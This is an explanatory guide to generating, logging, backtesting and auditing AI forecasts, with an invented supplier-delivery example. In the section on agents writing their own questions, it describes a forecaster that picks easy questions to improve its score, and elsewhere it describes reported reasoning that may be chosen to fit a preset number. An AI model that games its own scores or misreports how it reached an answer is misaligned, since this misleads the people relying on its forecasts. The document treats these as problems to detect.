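Writing eight lines of resolution criteria for every concern is tedious, but the buyer can ask an AI system to do it. In the autumn of 2025, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch built a program that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions without human editing. They wanted the questions for testing AI forecasters, which takes far more questions than people can easily write, but a company could use the same method to write its own.

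### From a seed text to a finished question

The program starts from "seeds", texts that suggest a subject. Of the 2,500 seeds, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. Without seeds, language models tended to repeat themselves, choose topics too broad for a precise question, or lose touch with current events.

An AI agent reads each seed, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073. Another agent then rewrites each one as a full question with definitions, dates and a resolution source. In one example from its prompt, a question about war between China and Taiwan could become one about whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The prompt also rules out sources that may never exist, such as a one-off consultancy report on AI investment.

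Separate agents check every draft for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. For quality, the agent judges whether more research would lead to a better forecast. For resolvability, it has to open the named source and read the current value, if there is one. The program keeps a draft only if it gets the top mark on all three. Another agent then makes a quick forecast to catch trivial questions. The original plan was to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but there were so few that they were kept. Finally, the program groups similar questions and a language model removes the duplicates. The 1,499 questions that remained were about 11% of the drafts.

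Live search was essential. In earlier trials, models without it wrote questions that sounded reasonable but were already settled, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when the agency had moved it to 2026. They also invented resolution sources. Both faults are easy to miss because the wording may be perfect. The space mission question passes the clairvoyance test, but a forecast on it is useless because the answer is already known.

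Removing duplicates doesn't make the questions independent. The set includes one question on whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket will fly a second orbital mission and another on whether it will launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission, both within the same eleven weeks, so a single launch could resolve both. A comparison of 180 random pairs of questions on similar topics found no duplicates, but this is a light check. The largest topic has 337 questions, which make 56,616 pairs, and the comparison included 15 of them.

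### How good the questions were

Bosse and colleagues hired expert forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The experts accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper also prints counts of 122, 25 and 12, which add up to 159. The percentages fit a total of 149 if the first count should be 112.)

The experts rejected about a quarter of the questions, although the AI checkers had given every one top marks. The checkers seem to have been especially poor at spotting dull questions. The experts may have had a broader idea of "trivial" than a forecast near 0% or 100%, or the AI forecaster may have been unsure about things the experts found obvious.

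Another expert carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions and concluded that three should be annulled. In two cases the named source didn't publish the data that the question needed. In the third, a shutdown of the US government had stopped the data collection, which the question writer could hardly be blamed for. The authors started from a uniform prior, meaning that they considered every annulment rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before seeing the sample. Their estimate is therefore

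(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%,

with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their system matches or exceeds the quality of questions curated by people.

The comparison is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The paper gives no source for the Metaculus figure of 8%, which lies just inside the paper's own interval. If the true rate for the generated questions were also 8%, a sample of 100 would still contain three or fewer bad ones about 4% of the time. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and in how long they run. All the generated questions resolved within about three months, while some on Metaculus run for decades, so their sources have much more time to disappear. The researchers work for a company that sells forecasts, so an independent replication would be useful.

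Even a reliable annulment rate would measure only one aspect of question quality. A program could achieve a rate near zero by asking only about tomorrow's temperature.

### How other generators compare

*FutureWorld* (2026) comes close to doing that. It fills in templates with data from 72 websites to produce questions such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. Templates leave a language model little room to invent a source, but they can only produce kinds of question that somebody has already thought of.

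Most other recent generators write questions from news articles after the event, so that researchers can train or test a forecaster without waiting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had one language model write questions with short answers, such as a name, and a different model check them. The checker rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly support the answer. Over 40% of the questions it then selected contained the answer in their own text, although the prompt had told the first model to avoid this. The checker rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a simple text search caught the rest.

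Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) had one model write yes-or-no questions from news published before a cutoff date and another look up the outcomes in later news. They discarded any question that the second model couldn't resolve with high confidence. Those questions would otherwise count as annulled, so their method has no comparable annulment rate.

| Question set | Drafts | Kept | Evidence about errors |
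|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 14,073 | 1,499 (11%) | An expert would annul 3 of 100 |
| Chandak and colleagues, for training | 744,963 | 52,183 (7%) | A model that could read the source article answered 95% correctly |
| Chandak and colleagues, for testing | 1,000 | 302 (30%) | People filtered the questions left after automatic checks, but give no error rate |
| Turtel and colleagues | Not given | 5,620 | No error rate checked by people |

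The 95% in the table measures how often the stored answers match the articles, so it isn't comparable to the 96% of questions that Bosse and colleagues estimate are sound. An article can support an answer to a question that nobody would have thought to ask in advance. A buyer also can't rank the generators by how much they discarded. *FutureSim* (2026) went from over 10,000 articles to 330 questions, or 3%, which could mean that the drafts were poor or that the filter was strict.

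The evidence that checking helps is better. When Chandak and colleagues trained a forecaster on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it got worse, possibly because it learned to look for answers leaked in the questions. It improved when they trained it on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more with only 10,000 that had passed every filter.

### Biases in generated questions

Generated questions can be clear and resolvable but still have predictable answers. Bosse and colleagues noticed this when the agent asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. The answer is almost always no, because governments and bodies such as the European Union work slowly. A forecaster that always answered no to these questions would do very well on them without knowing anything about the plans. Across all the generated questions, 29% resolved yes, which is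 close to the usual share on Metaculus, so the overall rate doesn't reveal the problem.

When a model writes questions after the event, the bias is in the opposite direction. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that newspapers report what happened and seldom mention what didn't. In one dataset of generated questions, they found one asking whether someone would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would ask that beforehand unless they knew something, so the detail reveals the answer. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the estimate is subjective.

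They also measured how much such clues could help a forecaster by training a small language model from 2021 on the same dataset and giving it no news. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. On questions that people had written for Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a partial remedy. A language model changes the key names in a question but keeps the theme, so a question about a strike at one company might become one about a strike at another. More of the questions then resolve no. Paleka and colleagues think this helps, but they still found the resulting questions far too specific.

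The buyer's questions are about the future, so she should mainly watch for questions about announced plans. If she gives an agent her suppliers' press releases as seeds, it will probably write questions about whether new factories will open on schedule and whether mergers will close by June. Before paying for forecasts, she can look up how often her suppliers have met such dates. If they hardly ever have, she can request later deadlines or questions about something else.

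### When the forecaster writes its own questions

If the buyer asks one agent to write twenty questions about her suppliers and forecast the answers, the agent might mostly ask whether a given supplier will go bankrupt within three months, and answer 2% each time. It would be right about nearly all of these questions, but she would learn very little.

This would also improve its score. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says p, its expected score is

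p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

That comes to about 0.02 for events at 2% and 0.21 for events at 30%. Choosing the easier questions makes the agent's score ten times better without improving its forecasting. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, because an agent that writes about whatever its research made clear will tend to write questions it can already answer.

An experiment in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the question writer can affect a forecaster's results. The system in the experiment writes questions from the day's news and forecasts the answers itself. For training, it identified the kinds of question its forecaster got wrong and wrote more of them. The same forecaster's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%. In one example, the original writer asked who would win a women's weightlifting final, which was nearly decided,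 while the new version asked for the winner's total in kilograms, which was much harder to predict.

The forecaster's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well on the harder questions as before, so those questions were not simply unpredictable. Chen and colleagues didn't try steering the writer towards the forecaster's strengths, but doing so would very likely raise the accuracy. They turned steering off when they compared their system with rivals. They also entered it in FutureX, an outside test with new questions every week, where it ranked first for three weeks in a row, which is better evidence than a high score on its own questions. Turtel and colleagues took a similar precaution by testing their forecaster on 293 questions from Metaculus as well as on generated ones.

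A buyer can run a small test by having a colleague write some of the questions. If the agent does much better on its own questions than on the colleague's, its questions may be too easy.

### Dividing the work

The safest arrangement is for one agent to write the question, another to criticise it, and a person to approve the wording before a third agent makes the forecast. The writer needs to be told what the buyer has to decide. The critic should see the question without the writer's arguments for it, and preferably run on a different model, because a model may overlook an ambiguity that it would have written itself. The forecaster should start a fresh session with the approved text and no indication of the writer's own probability estimate.

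The person is there partly because a program built to write test questions serves a different purpose from the buyer's. Bosse and colleagues tell their agent to aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70%, and to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. This is sensible for comparing forecasters, but the buyer chose a threshold of 90% of deliveries because anything less would stop her production line. If the agent expected the supplier to deliver about 97%, it might move the threshold to 97%, and the forecast would no longer help her decide about the standby contract. She should tell the agent which numbers are fixed, and check that it hasn't changed them.

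She also knows things that the agents can't look up. Suppose the writer proposes asking whether the supplier's next annual report will show that at least 95% of its deliveries arrived on time. A colleague who has read the earlier reports may know that they don't include this figure. Two of the three annulments in the sample of 100 happened because the source didn't include the figure that the question needed. The critic has even less information about her own question, because the resolution source is her firm's ledger, which web search won't find. Someone in the receiving office has to confirm that the ledger records what the question needs.

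Approval has to come before the forecast, because a buyer who has already seen "30%" may adjust the wording towards the answer she wants.

All this checking takes many agent runs. Bosse and colleagues ran an agent on each of 2,500 seeds, then one rewriting agent and four checking agents on each of 14,073 drafts. That makes 72,865 runs, or about 49 for every question they kept. The cost in money is hard to estimate. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of forecasting benchmarks in which none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

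The buyer needs far fewer runs because she already knows what she wants to ask about. Her main concern is the time a person spends checking the questions. If she ordered twenty questions of the quality that the experts saw, she could expect three or four dull ones and one or two with a flaw. At ten minutes a question, which is a guess, a colleague would need more than three hours to find them. She could save time by asking only for questions that affect a decision.

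## Keeping a forecast log

The supplier question resolves in April 2027. By then the buyer may not remember exactly what she asked, and the company that sells the agent may have replaced the model behind it. A new finance director who wants to know whether the forecasts were worth paying for will have to rely on what somebody wrote down at the time.

### What an entry holds

An entry in a forecast log should contain enough information for a stranger to check the forecast without asking anyone involved. Each field resolves a specific doubt the stranger might have.

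| Field | Doubt that remains without it |
|---|---|
| Question and criteria, word for word | Did the agent forecast the same event that the resolver later looked up? |
| Probability | Did "quite likely" mean 55% or 80%? |
| Time of the forecast | Could the agent already have known the outcome? |
| Model and version | Does the record describe the system now on sale? |
| Prompt and tools | Did the prompt hint at an answer? Could the agent search the web? |
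| Sources retrieved | What did the agent know? |
| Who asked, and for what decision | Could the answer have changed anything? |
| Later updates | Which probability did the firm have when it acted? |
| Resolution, with evidence | Did the resolver apply the criteria or go by memory? |
| Score and scoring rule | Did somebody pick the formula after seeing the results? |

The time field may need more than a date. *Inside the Trap* (2026), a paper on the servers that run AI agents, had an AI predict the results of its experiments and recorded the times to the second. One set of predictions reached GitHub, a public code-hosting site, almost 22 minutes after the jobs went to the computing cluster but two hours before any job ended. A log with only the date couldn't show that these predictions were made blind. Another set was saved after its experiment had finished but before anyone had fetched the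 results. An exact time can't show that the AI hadn't seen those results, so the claim depends on transcripts of its tool calls, which are not in the public repository. The buyer would face the same doubt if her agent could read the goods-received ledger, since by late March the ledger nearly contains the answer.

The model version is easy to lose because providers offer aliases such as "latest", which they can point at a new model at any time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a grading model under such an alias, and its main runs did not record which version replied. A separate test on the same day did, and the reported version was the same for all 2,250 requests. A buyer who notices a year later that the version is missing won't have a same-day test to consult. Even when the version is logged, the buyer is relying on the provider to report it accurately. *IMMACULATE*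 (2026) proposes that providers publish a digital fingerprint of each model, so that auditors can send random queries and test whether that model is answering.

The log needs the exact prompt because rewording a question can change the answer. A model's "temperature" setting controls how randomly it picks words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers who set it to zero to get identical replies still need repeat tests, because small numerical differences and unannounced model updates can change the output.

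The log should keep the text the agent retrieved, not just the links, because web pages change and an auditor who follows an old link may read something the agent never saw. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and that its owners were still updating in 2023. The log should also keep the agent's rationale, which colleagues can check long before the outcome is known.

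### Rules for keeping it

Even a complete entry is poor evidence if its owner can change it afterwards. The buyer should lock each entry before the outcome is known and never delete one. If she mistypes a probability, she should add a correction that refers to the earlier entry and leave the mistake visible.

The log should also keep the earlier forecast when she updates it. If she overwrote January's 30% with February's 55%, a reader in April would think she had expected a shortfall all along, although she based her January decision on a much lower figure. She also couldn't score the January forecast under any rule, because the log would no longer contain it.

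The log also has to include questions that have no forecast or no result. In *FutureSim*, the model Qwen3.6 Plus gave forecasts on only 121 of 330 questions (36.7%). The test scores each unanswered question as 0, on a scale where a confident correct answer earns 1 and a confident wrong one earns −1. A log that omitted unanswered questions would hide the other 209. Each annulled question needs an entry giving the reason, because otherwise an owner could annul embarrassing questions without anyone seeing how many there were.

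The last rule concerns repeated runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed financial data and gave yes-or-no conclusions. For three of the models, two runs on identical data disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make 6,075 forecasts three times each and found much less variation, with only about 4% of the variance coming from differences between repeated calls. The buyer can't know in advance how much her own forecasts will vary between runs.

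Suppose three runs on the supplier give 17%, 30% and 34%, and the standby contract is worth signing above 20%. A colleague who would rather save the $40,000 can quote the first run, and one who wants the contract can quote either of the others. The buyer should therefore decide beforehand which number to use. *CFOs Meet LLMs* used the mean of its three calls; the median is equally reasonable and less sensitive to one odd run. She should log all three runs, along with any that crashed, and start them close together, because, as *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out, extra runs don't necessarily make a result more reliable if the model's behaviour shifts while they are being collected.

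### The supplier entry

In the invented example, the second supplier has extended the deadline for its standby contract offer from the end of December to 8 January. The buyer asks the agent on 4 January, signs the contract two days later, and asks again in February.

| Field | First entry | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14 | 19, updating 14 |
| Time | 4 January 2027, 10:20 UTC | 15 February 2027, 09:40 UTC |
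| Question | "Will fewer than 90% of the units ordered for delivery between 1 January and 31 March 2027 be booked as accepted in the buyer's goods-received ledger by 10 April 2027?" | Unchanged |
| Criteria | The full fine print, copied into the entry | Unchanged |
| Probability | **30%** | **55%** |
| Runs | 17%, 30%, 34%; the median counts | 48%, 55%, 61%; the median counts |
| Model and version | Version of 2 December 2026, as returned with each run | Version of 20 January 2027, as returned with each run |
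| Prompt and tools | Full prompt attached; web search | Same prompt plus a ledger extract; web search |
| Sources | Text of 41 web pages | Text of 38 web pages; ledger extract of 10 February |
| Asked by, and why | The buyer, to decide on the standby contract by 8 January; worth signing above 20% | The buyer, to decide how many units to order from the standby supplier for March |
| Resolution and evidence | Blank until 12 April 2027 | Blank until 12 April 2027 |
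| Score | Blank until resolution; Brier score | Blank until resolution; Brier score |

Most of the 25-point increase comes from the ledger extract. It shows 2,600 of January's 3,300 units as accepted, so 700 are still missing, and the supplier can miss only 1,000 over the whole quarter before the answer becomes yes. But the provider also changed the model between the two dates, which may account for some of the increase. A reader can see this only because the log records both model versions. In April the financial controller will add the ledger export, the answer and the scores as a new entry and leave these two entries unchanged.

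### Proving when a forecast was made

These rules are enough if everyone trusts the person who keeps the log, but a company selling forecasts can't assume that. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even an append-only log requires trust in its operator when the operator runs it on its own systems. The simplest remedy is to publish every forecast immediately, but the buyer doesn't want her supplier to read that she gives it a 30% chance of failing.

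She can instead publish a commitment, which fixes the forecast without revealing it. This relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same one. The steps are:

1. The buyer saves the finished entry as a file.
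2. Her computer generates a long random string, known as a salt, and she keeps it secret.
3. She joins the two and computes the fingerprint H = SHA-256(entry + salt), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function.
4. She publishes H somewhere that records the time and that she can't edit.
5. After the outcome, she reveals the entry and the salt. Anyone can repeat step 3 and compare the result with H.

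The salt matters because there are so few possible forecasts. Without it, a supplier that knew the rest of the entry could compute the fingerprints of all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The salt adds a long random string to the calculation, so the supplier would have to guess that string too.

The hash function also matters. In *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, an exercise from the Cryptopals cryptography set, readers forge a prediction. The forger publishes a fingerprint before the baseball season, waits for the results of all 2,430 games, and then constructs a document that contains the right scores and matches the fingerprint. This works only with a weak hash function.

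For step 4, the buyer can use a timestamp service. According to *TimeMark* (2026), Haber and Stornetta proposed ways in 1991 to prove that a document existed by a given time without revealing its contents. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) used two such services for its sealed files. A commercial authority signed each fingerprint together with the time, and a free service called OpenTimestamps anchored the fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that the researchers didn't control.

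Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, apply the same method to AI forecasters. Each agent commits to its probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions. Once the deadline has passed, it reveals them, and a program on a public blockchain checks them against the commitment. This also keeps agents from copying one another. (The paper's results are simulated, so they don't show how well any real agent forecasts.)

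A commitment proves that a forecast existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The buyer could commit to 5%, 30%, 60% and 95% on the same morning and reveal only the one that looks best in April. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that their system prevents selective reporting, which may be true of a single registered agent. But anyone can register, so a developer could enter ten agents and advertise only the best performer.

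Numbering the entries and including each entry's fingerprint in the next one help auditors detect deletions, because removing an entry breaks the chain. An auditor should count any commitment that its owner never opens as a missing forecast. The owner could still keep a second, secret log, so they have to tell the auditor which log counts, and preferably which questions it will cover, before the first outcome.

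### Why a backtest is weaker evidence

A forward log is slow. The buyer waits more than three months for one outcome, while a developer can backtest on hundreds of old questions in a day. Paleka and colleagues still call asking unresolved questions and waiting for the outcomes the gold standard, because a backtest can expose the forecaster to information about the outcome in several ways.

The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a developer collects questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, because a no would not have been known until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster that knew they had resolved by August 2024. A developer can avoid the problem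 by keeping only questions for which either answer would have been known by the time of the test.

Search is a bigger source of leaked answers, even though developers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib and colleagues tested this restriction on 393 resolved Metaculus questions with Google and on 389 of them with DuckDuckGo. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages that gave strong clues raised the figures to 71% and 81%. Some pages had been updated since their stated date, and some old articles had newer sidebars. A 2016 article, for example, had a sidebar link about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which was the answer to the question.

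They then had a language model forecast 93 of the questions with different sets of pages. With clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer, the score was 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect on an ordinary backtest would be smaller. A language model also sorted the pages, and its ratings matched those of human annotators about three quarters of the time.

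The search would still be unfair if every leaked page were removed, because today's search engine determines which old pages appear. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

The model's training data can also contain the outcome. Developers try to avoid this by asking about events after the model's training cutoff, but stated cutoffs are approximate. Paleka and colleagues recommend the model's release date as a safer limit, provided nobody has since added newer facts to its standing instructions.

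### Measuring the leak

Testers often check for leaked training data by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. Four failed the check, although none could have memorised an outcome. A model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, so its forecasts get worse for later questions even if nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this effect from memorisation, however many questions the tester adds.

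They also show that a model needs only a faint memory of the outcome to benefit. Let b be the Brier score of an honest forecast, and suppose that memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the true outcome. The new score is

(1 − w)² b.

If a forecast made without knowing the outcome is 30% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 65%, cuts the score to 0.35² ≈ 0.12, which is three quarters of the improvement a perfect memory would give.

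To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on invented news articles that were identical except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. On questions with 64 such articles each, the copy trained on the outcomes beat the other by 0.063 in Brier score. On questions with no articles, the two copies scored about the same.

Measuring leakage in a commercial model requires a comparison that is free of leakage. For GPT-5.5, Zhang and Stadie used forecasts that two related models had made for ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it, which suggests leakage, though only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff. With another method, they found no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, but that method could have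 missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. A buyer's own log also contains forecasts made before the outcomes were known, so she can use it for the same kind of comparison when she backtests a new agent.

Random guessing isn't a safe baseline either, because a model can beat it without having seen the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models only a date and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. It measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which guessing would do half the time. Models trained only on text from before the outcomes scored up to 64%, apparently because of learned expectations about particular dates and periods. Six of seven modern models beat one of these models on the same questions, so those six had probably memorized something about the outcomes. It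 is unclear whether this improves real forecasts of growth, because the study had too few quarters to detect a gain of less than about 9%.

### What a backtest is still good for

A developer can't wait a year to find out whether each new search tool helps. Running the old and new versions on the same past questions gives a quick answer, and the comparison may still be fair if both have the same leaks. However, Paleka and colleagues caution that one version may exploit a leak better than the other. A buyer can reasonably use a backtest to reject bad agents before starting a log with the rest.

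*FutureSim* is a backtest that replays the news from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. An agent can search the articles published up to the simulated date and submit or revise up to five possible answers to each question, with a probability for each. Each new day brings that day's articles and the outcomes of any questions that have resolved. The articles come from stored copies, and the agent has no access to the live web, where a search can reveal later events even with a date limit. The researchers had found that the search service Brave, when limited to January 2026, returned a page naming the medallists of a ski race held on 8 February.

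The best agent, GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first in its final forecasts for 25% of the questions, and several others scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts. FutureSim is still a backtest, because its researchers wrote and filtered the questions after the events, but its replay allows experiments that a live test can't repeat. In one, GPT-5.5 got 31% right when it considered each question separately, one day before the question resolved and without its earlier forecasts. In another, the researchers started every agent with the weakest agent's forecasts. The agents could see that these were scoring badly, but none recovered enough to match the score for making no forecasts.

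GPT-5.5 may have improved partly because separate prompts let it concentrate on one question at a time. Even so, both results suggest that agents stay too close to forecasts they have already seen. For her February update, the buyer should start a fresh session and leave January's 30% out of the prompt.

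## Checks to make before the outcome is known

On 4 January the buyer has a forecast of 30% and must wait more than three months to score it, but she can already look for mistakes. She can ask for a report of how the agent built the number and test each part, and she can ask the agent related questions to see whether its answers are consistent. Either check can expose a bad forecast, though a forecast that passes both may still be wrong.

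### Showing how the agent built the number

Most agents write arguments for and against and then give a probability, with no calculation connecting the two. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AuditForecast, that requires this calculation. The agent first picks a quantitative model that suits the question, looks up the model's inputs and calculates a base probability. It then lists "factors", current developments that the model leaves out, and gives the evidence for each factor and how much that factor should change the odds.

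The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the probability of yes after seeing some evidence E, and also the probability of no. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | yes) / P(E | no).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the same kind of multiplier that the buyer used to combine the answers in her question cluster. With several factors, the agent multiplies the base odds o₀ by every ratio and converts the result back:

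o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ, and p = o/(1 + o).

Suppose the supplier delivered less than 90% of the buyer's parts in four of the past twenty quarters. The base probability is 20%, so the base odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The agent has read that another customer placed a very large order with the supplier, and it assigns this a ratio of 2.0. It has also read that the supplier opened a second production line, and it assigns this a ratio of 0.85. The odds become 0.25 × 2.0 × 0.85 = 0.425, and the forecast is 0.425/1.425, or about 30%.

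The buyer can now check which inputs her decision depends on. The standby contract is worth signing if the forecast is above 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, any ratio above about 1.18 for the rival order keeps the forecast above that threshold, so she doesn't need to know whether 2.0 is exactly right. The delivery history matters more. If the supplier had fallen short in two of the twenty quarters, the same factors would give 16%, and she shouldn't sign. She should therefore have someone recount those quarters before she argues about the production line.

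A report from AuditForecast contains the kind of mistake a reader can catch. The question was whether Apple shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent started from an overnight price of $296.71, assumed that the shares were as likely to rise as to fall, with a standard deviation of 1.53% a day, and calculated a base probability of 23.6%. It then multiplied the odds by 0.85 because stock-index futures were down, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly passed $300 during the day but closed above it only once, and by 1.12 because of good results and a share buyback. The final forecast was 18.6%, and the answer was no.

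The first factor looks doubtful. The overnight price was already 0.4% below the previous close, and the agent took it an hour after the futures figures, so the base probability may already include the weak market. Without that factor the forecast would be 21.2%, so the reader can see that the mistake, if it is one, is small. Three "deep research" agents, which browse at length and write long reports, gave 75%, 45% and 43% for the same question, but readers could not measure the effect of a similar mistake from the prose in those reports.

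### How well it worked

Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast on live questions from Polymarket, Kalshi and FutureX that resolved in April and May 2026. They used 831 questions for the two GPT-5.4 models and 709 for Gemini 3 Flash. They compared AuditForecast with the same models searching and reasoning in the ordinary way, and with the market price at the time of each forecast. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, where lower is better.

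| Model and platform | Ordinary search and reasoning | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

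AuditForecast beat ordinary reasoning in all six comparisons and the market in four. On Polymarket, GPT-5.4 gained most on cryptocurrencies and stocks, which have standard price models. On sports it scored 0.2517, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Every question resolved within a week of the forecast, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of a supplier's next three months.

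The base probability seems to account for most of the forecast's accuracy. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, it scored 0.0980 alone and 0.0938 with the factors added.

The structure of a report matters as well as its form. In another test, Cao and colleagues told the agent to list its evidence, weight each item and combine the weights however it liked. The agent nearly always started at 50% and added or subtracted from there. Its reports had numbers in every field, but the 50% had no basis, and its forecasts scored worse. If a report on the supplier starts at 50%, the buyer should ask why.

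### Where such a report can mislead

As with the question cluster, multiplying the ratios assumes that the factors are independent. If the agent adds that the supplier has begun quoting longer delivery times, with a ratio of 1.5, the forecast rises to 39%. But the same large order may explain the longer times, in which case the agent has counted the same news twice.

AuditForecast requires the agent to merge factors that share a cause. In a small test, Cao and colleagues removed this check. For events where the check had led the agent to merge factors, the average number of factors rose from 1.12 to 2.62 and the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. Even with the check, two language models acting as judges put the rate of double counting at 5.8% and 8.7%, compared with 12.7% without it.

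The ratios are also judgements, however exact they look. Nobody has counted how often a large rival order comes before a bad quarter, so the 2.0 is the agent's opinion. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 questions, many factors recurred in different words. For 14% of these, the model's judgement of which answer the factor favoured differed between runs.

After the events resolved, a language model looked up what happened and graded the factors in GPT-5.4's stock forecasts. It graded 73% as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, with far more overstated than understated. GPT-5.4 also left some of what it had found out of its forecasts. Its search summaries for 22 April often mentioned news about a ceasefire with Iran, which was driving the market up, but only about half of that day's forecasts included it as a factor.

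These grades are weak evidence because the judge knew the outcome. A sensible factor that lowers the odds by 15% will look wrong whenever the stock then rises. A single result can't show whether a ratio should have been 0.85 or 0.95, just as it can't show whether a forecast should have been 30% or 35%.

The stated calculation may not be how the agent reached its number. The warning from Xu and colleagues about unfaithful reasoning applies to arithmetic too. An agent that starts at 20% and has already settled on 30%, perhaps because it saw that figure somewhere, needs ratios that multiply to about 1.7, such as 2.0 and 0.85. The arithmetic is correct whether the agent derived the forecast from the ratios or chose the ratios to fit the forecast. To test this, the buyer can give the evidence behind the 2.0 to a fresh session, without the base probability or the final forecast, and ask for the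 ratio. If the answer is far from 2.0, she should distrust the original figure.

### Whether the answers fit together

A set of probabilities is coherent if all of them could be correct at once. De Finetti proved that a set is coherent exactly when nobody could combine bets at those probabilities into a guaranteed profit. Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality* using this theorem to test language models. The test needs only the model's answers, so it can be run before the outcomes are known.

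Let S be the shortfall in the supplier question, and let A be the event that the supplier asks for payment in advance by 31 March. Suppose the agent puts A at 20%, S at 30%, and S at 60% if A happens. When the buyer asks how likely it is that S will not happen, the agent answers 85%. When she asks how likely it is that both A and S will happen, it answers 18%.

| Check | Rule | The agent's answers | Result |
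|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(S) + P(not S) = 1 | 30% + 85% = 115% | Fails |
| Conjunction | P(A and S) is no higher than the smaller of P(A) and P(S), and no lower than P(A) + P(S) − 1 or zero | 18%, where 0% to 20% is allowed | Passes |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(S if A) = P(A and S) | 20% × 60% = 12%, not 18% | Fails |

If the agent traded at its own probabilities, somebody could charge it 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a shortfall and 85 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. The seller would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whatever the supplier did. The violation matters to the buyer because the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions about her contract. She should sign it if the chance of a shortfall is 30%, but not if it is 15%, as the 85% implies.

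A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. She can compare the two reports to see whether, for instance, only one mentions the rival order.

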